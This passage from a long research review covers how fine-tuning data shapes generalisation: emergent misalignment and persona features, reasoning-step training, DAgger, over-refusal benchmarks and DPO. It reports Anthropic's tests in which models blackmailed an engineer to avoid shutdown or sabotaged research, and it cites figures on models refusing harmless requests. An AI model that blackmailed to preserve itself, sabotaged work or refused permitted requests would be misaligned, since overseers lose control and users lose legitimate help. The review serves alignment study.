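"Give harmful answers" is a shorter rule than "give harmful answers about car maintenance and good answers about everything else". If training favours simple rules, it should favour the shorter one. Experiments by Soligo and colleagues support this explanation, as does a failed attempt by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues to find a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice using different schedules for the size of the training steps, which can change the result of training.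 No schedule produced a model that fitted the financial advice as well but behaved meaningfully better elsewhere.

Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because what counts as simple depends on what the model has already learned. "Answer like a villain" is a simple rule only for a model that already has a good idea of what a villain is like. If simplicity were absolute, the same rule would win at every stage of pretraining, but the same insecure code made some copies of one model worse and others slightly safer. In the cheese experiment, two models of the same design also learned different values from the same transcripts.

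*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that models generalise broadly because they have to find a small change that fits the data. It compared how much harmful behaviour models showed within the topic of their training data and outside it, and found that limiting the changes fine-tuning could make did little to alter the relationship. If the explanation were right, tighter limits should have made the models generalise more broadly.

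### Has the model adopted another character?

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as a change in character. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens one of these characters, because doing so makes the bad advice more likely, and the model also takes on the rest of that character's behaviour.

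They looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separated the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features. One feature that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them behave better. Several of the other features with the strongest effects were related to sarcasm. Some of the reasoning models that had learned to give bad answers also wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy persona".

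Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. Such stories are a plausible source of the character. The results don't prove that fine-tuning works only through such features, since a model could produce the same behaviour in several ways.

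If character matters, harmful text should have more effect when the model treats it as its own words. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with prompts containing examples of harmful financial advice, presenting the same text either as the assistant's earlier answers or as documents. The model then gave misaligned answers to 32.4% of other questions when the text appeared as its own answers, and 0.7% when it appeared as documents. For dangerous advice about sports, the figures were 33.8% and 1.0%. Because the content was the same, a rule about content alone cannot explain the difference. The test used prompts, and fine-tuning may work differently.

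In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the character explanation. They reason that if fine-tuning gave a model a generally evil character, it should behave badly everywhere. They recorded the original model's internal activity on 822 user prompts and measured how far each prompt's activity lay from the average for the training data. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

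As a control, Li, Dai and colleagues told four ordinary models to act evil. Distance from the training data then had almost no relationship to the evil score (average correlation −0.08), compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned versions of the same models. But the models varied widely. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the correlation was −0.66 when told to be evil and −0.65 when fine-tuned, so the control doesn't separate the two in that model.

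Their results do rule out a single evil character that takes over in every situation. In one test, they took the pattern of internal activity associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, which would make little sense if both models had adopted the same character in the same way. But a model could still adopt a character mainly in situations that resemble its training data, just as a person's character shows more in some settings than in others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) supports this possibility, reporting that behaviour learned in one context spreads more widely when the model's internal representation of that context is close to its representation of its default character.

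Wang and colleagues reversed the effect quickly, which also suggests that fine-tuning had mostly changed which behaviour the model expressed. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows, in a deliberately artificial setting, that a model can contain several ways of behaving and that training can select one without altering the others.

### Are the contrasting examples missing?

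A dataset of insecure code contains no examples of the model answering other questions well. A model trained on it may generalise broadly because nothing in the data limits the bad behaviour to code. If so, adding ordinary conversations should confine the behaviour to its original topic. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports results that fit this prediction. When half of the training data was ordinary chat and half was bad advice, only one of six models became noticeably misaligned, and it gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

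Contrasting examples can also have the opposite effect. In the bird-name experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the requests with old-fashioned answers all came from a user called Michael. The researchers added requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use. With 20,000 of these, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael in a nineteenth-century style rose from 8.1% to 71.9% on questions that weren't about birds. Answers to other users stayed modern.

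Their regression explains why. Let m be the number of contrasting examples, which have the same task but neither the name nor the trait. The weight on the name becomes

u = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + m)).

With the earlier values of a and c and 5,000 examples of the trait, u is 0.03 with no contrasting examples and 0.76 with 100,000. The contrasting examples show that the task doesn't produce the trait, so training ties the trait to the name instead. The trait then appears in any conversation where the name does, whatever the task.

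Clarke and colleagues checked that this was not just due to more data. In the bird experiment, general instructions had no effect when they replaced the modern bird names, and modern names for the same species produced the strongest contrast. They also found the pattern in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training on mislabelled images with a white patch in the corner made it misread 9.8% of other digits that had the patch. Adding correctly labelled images without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Such a network has no character to adopt, so contrast can make a behaviour spread without one.

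The contrasting examples affected when the persona appeared, but they don't explain what the model learned to associate with Michael. Nothing in the lists of birds describes how people in the nineteenth century wrote about other subjects, so the model must have got that from pretraining, as the character explanation would predict.

This also makes it risky to conclude that ordinary chat has removed a problem. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examined seven experimental set-ups and found that researchers can mistake a difference between training and test prompts for a change in how a model generalises. A model may behave well in a test only because the test lacks a cue that was in its training data. Deployed models also carry habits into the wrong situations. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found such failures in all seven models it searched, including models from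 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and rewording the prompts made only a small difference.

To teach its assistant when deletion is acceptable, the filing company would need pairs of transcripts that differ in little except whether a user asked for the deletion. In one, a user asks a clerk to clear out duplicates and the clerk deletes them, and in the other nobody asks and the clerk leaves them alone. The company would also have to check for other differences between the transcripts with requests and those without. If every request to delete came from the accounts department, the assistant might learn that it can delete files for anyone in accounts.

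## Training on results without the steps or reasons behind them

Even carefully matched pairs of transcripts record only what the clerks did. A clerk who leaves forty duplicate scans alone may have been waiting for someone to ask, known that the scans belonged to a client, or not noticed that they were duplicates. A note of the clerk's steps or reasons would rule out some of these explanations.

To study how much such notes help, researchers have mostly used puzzles and mathematical tasks, where a program can check both the answer and the steps.

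### A task that is hard to learn from answers

In one parity task, each example is a string of eight bits, and the answer depends on a secret set of four positions. The answer is 1 if the bits in those positions include an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the answer for 10110010 is 1, the secret set could be any of 32 of the 70 possible sets.

Each further random string rules out about half of the wrong sets that remain. With 64 bits and a secret set of 32 positions, there are about 1.8 billion billion possible sets, yet 70 examples are almost always enough to leave only the right one. Finding that set is hard because a set with 31 of the 32 positions right agrees with the secret set on exactly half of all strings, the same as a set with none right. A learner that improves its guesses gradually therefore can't tell when it is close.

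Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that training on answers alone can fail on long strings unless it takes an impractical number of steps. Their proof applies to learners that see only a gradient averaged over the examples, which may contain small worst-case errors. The answers contain enough information to solve the problem, but gradient training has trouble extracting it. Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving simultaneous equations, needs only about as many examples as there are bits in the string to find the secret set of bits that determines the answer.

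Now suppose each example also shows partial results. The first ones each give the parity of two secret bits, the next ones combine those results in pairs, and so on up to the answer. In the eight-bit example, if the secret positions are 1, 3, 4 and 6, bits 1 and 3 give 0, bits 4 and 6 give 1, and together these give 1. With 64 bits, the learner has only 2,016 pairs to consider when finding which two bits produce the first partial result. Later steps are about as easy. Kim and Suzuki prove that a simplified transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct earlier results at every step. They gave the model a built-in function for combining two bits, so it had to learn only which positions to combine.

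Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion for the parity of a whole string. Their upper limit on the model's error grows linearly with the length of the string when the steps are visible, and exponentially when they aren't. This result is weaker than Kim and Suzuki's, because a high upper limit doesn't prove that the error is high. It also assumes an idealised learner that finds a solution at least as simple and stable as the one Lintilhac and Shaikh constructed by hand.

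### What visible steps save

Parity is an extreme case. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general theory. It considers a model that applies the same rule T times, adding one token each time. The last token is the answer, and the earlier ones are the working. One learner sees only prompts and answers, while another also sees the working. Both are tested on whether they get the answer right.

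The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the collection of possible rules is. A standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, D, the largest number of prompts for which the collection contains a rule for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Joshi and colleagues prove that a learner that sees the working, which is T tokens long, needs a number of examples that grows at most like D × log T. If it sees only the answers, the number can grow like D × T. When the working is 1,000 tokens long, its length multiplies the number by about 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, ignoring constants.

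The difference comes from counting how many ways the rules can behave. With the working visible, m examples amount to mT examples of choosing the next token, and the rules can behave on these in at most roughly (mT)ᴰ ways. With the working hidden, each prompt could have led to any of about 2ᵀ intermediate strings, so the limit rises to roughly (m2ᵀ)ᴰ. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the limit, which is D(log m + log T) with the working visible and, apart from a constant factor, D(log m + T) with it hidden.

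Two papers from 2026 improved on this. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that when the working is visible, the number of examples needed doesn't have to depend on the length of the working. When only the answers are visible, they found that the number can grow with that length at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the collection of rules, so hiding the steps can require many more examples or almost no extra ones.

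Their method could still need far more examples than necessary for some collections. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, fixed this by training several models on random resamples of the same examples and letting them vote on each token. The models may go wrong at different steps, but at each step most of them are usually right, so a longer working doesn't require more examples. When there are only two possible tokens, learning to reproduce the whole working takes no more data, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict one token.

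Visible steps can also make learning computationally feasible. Joshi and colleagues studied rules that output 1 when a weighted sum of the most recent bits reaches a threshold. If the steps are visible, linear programming can find a rule that fits them in a reasonable time. If the steps are hidden, no efficient method can learn these rules, assuming that a certain type of circuit is hard to learn, which follows from several standard cryptographic assumptions. They don't know whether seeing the steps also reduces the amount of data needed for these rules, so the only proven benefit is computational. For a finite set of candidate rules, they show that the data needed grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rules, whether or not the steps are visible.

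All of this assumes that one rule in the collection produced every step without error, and that the test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. Clerks' notes might not meet the first condition, since a clerk who explains a decision afterwards can leave out the check that settled it. The full disk does not meet the second, because the training data contain no such situation. The theory shows that steps help a learner find the right procedure for tasks like those in its data, but it gives no guarantee beyond them.

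### Search with its mistakes left in

Hanneke and colleagues introduce their theory with the example of a mathematics student who sees a master's false starts as well as the finished proofs. Experiments have tested whether false starts also help language models.

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was the first well-known experiment to compare training on the steps of a search with training on solutions alone. It used Countdown, a game in which a player combines numbers to reach a target, as in (8 + 2) × 3 + 5 = 35. The researchers ran simple search programs on 500,000 problems and wrote out each search as text, including the dead ends. Only about 57% of the searches reached the target. The researchers trained one small model from scratch on these searches and another on a correct solution to every problem, with no dead ends. The model trained on searches solved 51%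 of new problems, while the other solved 26%, even though the model trained on searches had seen far fewer correct solutions.

Comparing one run of each model is uneven, because a model trained on searches can try many combinations before it finishes, while a model trained on clean solutions writes down only one. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation. The model trained on clean solutions could therefore make many separate attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. This model consistently did better than the search-trained model on Countdown and consistently worse on Sudoku.

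Qin and colleagues found that on Countdown, the model trained on searches had copied the search program's inefficient strategies, and making the model larger didn't help. The model trained on clean solutions had found better strategies by itself and solved most problems within ten attempts. The written searches were also longer than necessary. When the researchers removed one step from each search, so that the search-trained model had to work it out internally, that model did about as well as the one trained on clean solutions. Sudoku requires a longer chain of decisions, and its search program solved 98% of the puzzles, so the model had a better example to copy.

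Reward-based training then raised the Countdown score of the model trained on searches to nearly 70%, well above the 57% scored by the program it had learned from. The same training made the model trained on clean solutions better at solving problems on the first attempt, but that model's attempts became so similar that extra attempts helped less.

Clean solutions were therefore enough for one of the two games, as long as the model could make many attempts and a program could pick out a correct one. A filing company has no program that can check forty attempts to tidy a folder and pick one the owner would accept.

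*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) trained models to find the shortest route through a network. Models trained only on answers did badly on large networks. Other models learned from either an efficient method that works through the network layer by layer, or a slower one that follows one route to the end, then goes back and revises its results when it finds a shorter route. With the same number of training tokens, the slower method produced the better model, even though its examples were longer and the model saw about a third fewer networks.

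Length alone didn't explain this result. Repeating steps of the efficient method to make its examples longer didn't help, and a third method that explored in random order produced the worst model. Alberghi and colleagues found that models trained on the slower method were more confident about the next token, and they suggest that its small, regular steps are easier to learn. However, every step in these examples was correct. They included routes whose totals later turned out to be too high, but no wrong sums.

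Some evidence suggests that real errors can help too. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a 2024 result in which models trained only on correct solutions reached 78% accuracy on hard mathematics problems, while those trained with half of the steps incorrect reached 94%. The models were very small, with 124 million parameters.

In the experiment by Slinko and colleagues, by contrast, a model got worse after training on unmarked failures. The results probably differ because of what follows the mistake. In a written search, the next lines show that the attempt missed the target and then return to an earlier point, so the model learns to recover from mistakes as well as make them. In a failed software repair, the error may remain until the end. A transcript in which a clerk moves a file to the wrong folder, notices and moves it back is therefore more useful than one in which the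 clerk leaves it in the wrong folder.

Training a model on someone else's working doesn't always teach it to correct itself. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a model that already reasoned before answering. After supervised fine-tuning on worked demonstrations, its average working grew from 7,148 to 8,361 tokens, but it went back to correct itself less often.

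### Steps that belong to another problem

A model that improves when shown the steps may not have learned the procedure. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some models saw only solutions, and others also saw the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A third group saw each maze with its correct solution but with the steps for a different maze.

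The model trained only on solutions solved 10.0% of new mazes. The one trained with the right steps solved 79.9%, and the one trained with steps from other mazes solved 83.3%. Irrelevant steps worked even better in a second experiment, which used more open, cave-like mazes. On a type of maze that those models hadn't trained on, the model with the right steps solved 62.1% and the model with irrelevant steps solved 95.4%.

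Models that trained on the right steps didn't always follow them either. In one test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in the training data, only about half of the correct solutions came after a valid search. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of right and wrong steps, varying the share of each. A small share of wrong steps reduced accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share grew. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness, which would also fit Alberghi and colleagues' poor results with steps in random order. Another possible explanation is that writing any text in a familiar format gives the model more computation before it answers.

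None of this contradicts the theory, in which the steps always come from the rule that produced the answer. But it means a model can improve after seeing steps without learning the procedure they describe. If the filing company added clerks' notes to its transcripts and the assistant made fewer mistakes, the company couldn't conclude that the assistant was following the notes.

### From refusals to reasons

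Steps show how someone got from a request to a result, while reasons explain why that result was acceptable and another wasn't. Reasons can therefore apply to situations that no example covers. The most detailed public evidence on training with reasons comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave models tasks at fictional companies, where they could protect themselves or their goals by doing something harmful. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company investigated this behaviour in its Claude 4 models and changed its training.

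The researchers considered three explanations for the behaviour. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, it might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap that left the models to fall back on pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful and harmless came from ordinary chats and included no tool use. In the tests, the model could read a company's emails and send its own, a type of situation that its safety data lacked.

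Several results support this diagnosis. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to that character. Training a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat-based reward training produced a small but significant improvement, although the model never needed the tools. This evidence is indirect, because a remedy's success doesn't show what caused the problem. But misconduct also fell during reward-based training on harmlessness, even without the new data, which makes it less likely that such training had caused the problem.

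Kutasov and colleagues first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't take the harmful option. The average rate of misconduct in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the model that Anthropic used to predict human preferences worked even less well.

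The researchers then generated responses with an extra instruction that told the model, for example, to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training, so it affected training only through the responses. As before, they kept only responses that avoided the harmful option. In one response from the first method, an AI that assesses damage to boats lists its goals and then briefly rejects sabotaging a rival system. In one from the second, an AI considers altering performance data, explains that this would falsify records and break a rule, and decides to raise its objections through proper channels. Training on responses generated with the most effective instruction reduced misconduct to about 3%.

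| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
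| The same advice, without the step that rewrites users' prompts | 2% |
| The same advice, without the step that rewrites responses | 19% |

The most surprising result in the table is that three million tokens of advice conversations reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely resembled the tests. In the advice conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the AI takes no action. In one, a security engineer at an electricity grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude explains why an earlier outage matters to the decision, suggests ways to speed up approval, and recommends that the grid's technical staff and leaders decide together.

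The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misconduct in the tests but not in the broader assessment. Anthropic had used dilemmas of this kind in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

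Another approach was to train on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to think and behave. This approach, which resembles the extra training stage in *Model Spec Midtraining*, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reward-based training. The stories could describe a character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions, though Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which parts of the stories mattered.

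### Did the reasons do the work?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough, and that teaching the principles behind it can work better. The gap between 15% and 3% supports this, because every response in both sets avoided the harmful option. They found similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the gap. The advice data also gave the model no actions of its own to copy.

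But the responses differed in more than their reasons. The extra instruction also encouraged openness, criticism of unfair rules and deference to people, any of which might have reduced misconduct. The last row of the table is also hard to interpret. Before the rewriting step, the advice already came from a model that had been told to follow the constitution, so it presumably gave reasons too, yet training on it still left misconduct at 19%. In the rewriting step, Claude read the relevant part of the constitution and revised each response to fit it better. This revision made a large difference, but that could have been because it improved the reasons, the advice itself or the tone.

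In one variation, the researchers put an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses during training, which reduced misconduct further. The model may have learned more from good behaviour despite a bad instruction, whatever reasons the response gave.

The reasons in all of these datasets were explanations that the AI gave to the user. Kutasov and colleagues had turned off Claude's extended thinking, the private working that it can do before it answers. After training on the advice, the model wrote about privacy and legitimate authority when it rejected blackmail in a test. It may have rejected blackmail for those reasons, or it may have learned to write such explanations while something else changed its behaviour. The maze experiments show that a model can benefit from written steps unrelated to its problem.

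Researchers could test this with the same method by keeping the good behaviour in each transcript but replacing its reasons with equally long ones from an unrelated dilemma. If misconduct still fell to about 3%, the content of the reasons could hardly be responsible. *Model Spec Midtraining* found that explanations worked better than equally long lists of rules, which is some evidence that the content matters.

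Anthropic was also studying its own models, with its own tests and its own description of good behaviour. Its researchers compared many versions of the data on the same few tests, which tends to make the best-scoring version look better than it is. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 19% against 1%, and the broader assessment, also Anthropic's, provides a partial check. Kutasov and colleagues caution that a score of 0% on these tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was still running simulations to look for such behaviour in frontier models from six developers, including its own models (Anthropic, 2026).

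The filing company could still reasonably ask its clerks to write down their reasons. A note such as "I kept the copies because I can't restore a scan once it's gone, and nobody has told me which one is the original" would apply to a full disk even if no clerk had ever dealt with one. But the notes would have to be honest. If a clerk never noticed the duplicates and made up a careful reason for keeping them, the assistant would learn from a decision that nobody had made.

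## What happens when rejected answers and warnings are added

Even honest notes would cover only the situations the clerks got into. An assistant that imitates the clerks will sometimes make a mistake that none of them made, such as moving a client's scans into the wrong year, and the transcripts don't show how to recover from it.

### How mistakes build up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains how mistakes can compound when a learner imitates a demonstrator. Suppose the learner chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator reached, and a task takes T steps. If the learner recovered at once from every mistake, it would make about εT mistakes per task. But a mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations in which the learner makes more mistakes, so the expected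 number can grow in proportion to εT².

In a filing task with 50 steps and a 1% error rate at each step, an assistant that always recovers makes half a mistake on average, while one that gets every step wrong after its first mistake makes about 11. With 100 steps, the averages are 1 and about 37.

In 2011 they presented a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A developer trains the learner on an expert's demonstrations and then lets it attempt the task. The expert records the right action for each situation the learner got into. The developer adds these corrections to the earlier data, retrains the learner on all of it and repeats the process. In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a poor learner doesn't spend all its time in situations that a better one would avoid.

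Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, the learner's mistakes add at most about uTε to the total penalty, where T is the length of the task. ε is the lowest error rate that any available rule achieves on the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When mistakes are easy to repair, u is small and the added penalty grows only in proportion to T. When a mistake is permanent, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain imitation. A clerk can move a misfiled scan back but can't restore one whose only copy was deleted, so the guarantee is weakest for deletion, the action that worries the filing company most.

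The method also works for language models. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to repair software with help from a larger one. At each turn, a random draw determined which model acted, and the large model's share of the turns shrank as training went on. Whichever acted, the small model learned to reproduce what the large one would have done. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 27.3% of 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, compared with 22.9% after imitating only the large model's successful attempts. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%.

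Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how much the 4-billion-parameter model's predictions differed from the large model's in situations the small model had reached. With plain imitation, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10, which is consistent with the theory.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a simpler version of DAgger. The learner starts a task, and an expert model takes over at a random turn and is not told that another model did the earlier work. The method lacks DAgger's guarantee because the expert's actions determine the situations after the switch.

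The filing company could do the same by letting its assistant work on a copy of the files while a clerk writes down the right action at each step. But the clerk can correct the assistant only in situations that come up during practice. If no practice task includes a full disk, the clerk will never write down what to do when the disk is full.

### Refusing too much and guessing too much

A developer can also try to prevent mistakes by adding examples of refusals. Suppose every training request that mentions killing or poison is followed by a refusal. The examples fit the rule "refuse to help someone hurt people", but they also fit "refuse anything that mentions killing or poison". A model that learns the wider rule won't explain how to kill a frozen program or which houseplants are poisonous to cats. Training examples with helpful answers to harmless requests like these would contradict the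 wider rule.

Researchers call this failure over-refusal and measure it with safe requests that sound dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 962 prompts from the OR-Bench collection and 214 from XSTest, and counts both direct and indirect refusals. Human evaluators in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) were also told to count a response as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the information the user asked for.

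Some current models refuse often. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time on prompts classed as benign, though there were only 12 of these, each repeated five times. Across the whole test, which also included more sensitive prompts, it refused 97.2% of the time, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the time and DeepSeek R1 never refused. Refusal rates also depended heavily on the prompts' framing, and one change of framing raised Amazon Nova Pro's rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

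A developer could have decided to be strict about biology, so missing look-alikes may not be the cause. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics in its standard tests. But the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

A model can make the opposite mistake if its training data pair every question with an answer. People who write about a politician's birthday have usually looked it up, so the data contain a date rather than "I don't know". Next-word training then makes "I don't know" less likely after similar questions, even when the model has no information about the person. Human-written answers can't easily fix this, because the right examples depend on which questions the model can answer, rather than which ones the writer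 can. The developer has to find questions that this particular model gets wrong and pair them with a response such as "I don't know".

A related pattern appears when models judge text. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), human coders sorted 198 responses to moral dilemmas by whether they supported an action, opposed it or did neither. The coders put 24 responses in the "neither" categories, which covered uncertainty, refusal and judgements that an act was allowed but not required. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini classed every response as support or opposition.

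That test concerns interpretation, not factual knowledge, and it doesn't show that missing examples caused the habit. Models can also be too hesitant. In the benchmark by Belardinelli and colleagues, three models answered "unknown" when the correct answer was "false".

### The loss in direct preference optimization

Preference data can show a model where the boundary lies, because each item contains a good and a bad answer to the same request. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on such pairs with the loss

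L = −log σ(m), where m = β × [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))].

Here *a* is the preferred answer and *b* the rejected one. The model in training gives them probabilities π(a) and π(b), and a frozen copy saved before this stage gives them π₀(a) and π₀(b). The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns the margin m into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β, often 0.1, sets how quickly the loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

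*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each update has two parts. One raises the log-probability of the preferred answer, as supervised fine-tuning would, and the other lowers that of the rejected answer. Both parts have the same weight, β(1 − σ(m)), which shrinks as the margin m grows, so pairs the model has already learned affect the update less.

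Suppose the filing company prefers archiving the forty scans to deleting the copies. The table shows the assistant's probabilities before training and two possible results, with β = 0.1.

| | Before training | One possible result | Another possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive (preferred) | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Delete (rejected) | 40% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Anything else | 40% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.595 | 0.595 |

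Before training, the model and its frozen copy assign the same probabilities, so m is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If archiving rises to 40% and deletion falls to 10%, the bracket is log 2 − log 0.25 = log 8, or about 2.08. That makes m about 0.208 and the loss 0.595. If archiving falls to 10% and deletion falls to 2.5%, the bracket is log 0.5 − log 0.0625, which is also log 8. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on how much archiving has gained relative to deletion.

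### When the preferred answer becomes less likely too

Noam Razin and colleagues called this failure "likelihood displacement" in a 2025 paper. A developer who watches only the loss would see it fall steadily while the model became less likely to give the answer people preferred.

Training on a pair of preferred and rejected answers can make the preferred answer less likely because answers share the network's weights, so an update on one pair also changes the scores of answers outside it. If each answer had its own separate score, the update would only raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's, and the preferred answer would always become more likely.

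Training a model on "archive, don't delete" can make it more likely to do neither, as a toy model with two weights shows. The toy model scores each option on caution and on space saved. Archiving gets 1 for caution and 1 for space, deleting gets 0 and 2, and leaving everything alone gets 2 and 0. Both weights start at zero, so each option has a probability of one third. The training raises the weight on caution and lowers the weight on space. If the weights become 0.5 and −0.5, the total scores are 0 for archiving, −1 for deleting and 1 for leaving everything alone. The probabilities are then 24%, 9% and 67%.

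Training made archiving less likely, even though it was the preferred answer in the training pair. The probability of leaving everything alone rose the most, although that answer wasn't in the pair, because it is even less like deleting than archiving is. The company would therefore get an assistant that leaves the disk full.

A rejected answer shows the model what to avoid, but not which answers should become more likely instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland, which found that lowering the probability of one answer, without doing anything else, shifts that probability towards alternatives the model already favours. The model's prior therefore affects the result here too. One safeguard is to add a term to the loss that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. In the example with the table, this term would give a larger penalty when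 archiving fell to 10% than when it rose to 40%.

### What rejected answers contribute on new prompts

To find out what the rejected answers add over a whole training run, Wang, Wang and colleagues collected the trained model's answers to new prompts. They then calculated whether each half of the DPO update, at earlier points in training, moved the model towards or away from those answers.

For Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, the preferred answers accounted for most of the change in behaviour on prompts from the same source as the training data. On prompts from another collection, the preferred answers initially moved the model towards its final behaviour and the rejected answers moved it away, but these effects reversed later in training. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar pattern. Rejected answers may therefore affect how a model generalises more than how it behaves on familiar prompts.

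A model can move towards its final answers without improving, since those are just the answers it gives after training. The researchers checked this by removing the rejected half early in training, when it was moving the model away from its final answers. The resulting model won fewer comparisons with other models' answers, so the rejected half had been useful even then. They also found that gradually shifting the emphasis from preferred to rejected answers improved on standard DPO in tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters.

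### Training on wrong answers as if they were right

DPO makes the rejected answer less likely, but a developer can also train a model to imitate an incorrect attempt, in the hope that some of its reasoning is good. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from Mistakes*, using Qwen3-8B's attempts at mathematics problems. They fine-tuned some models only on attempts with correct final answers and others on an equal number with incorrect ones. Nothing in the training data marked the attempts as correct or incorrect.

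The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests and three tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Maths: correct attempts | Maths: incorrect attempts | General: correct attempts | General: incorrect attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
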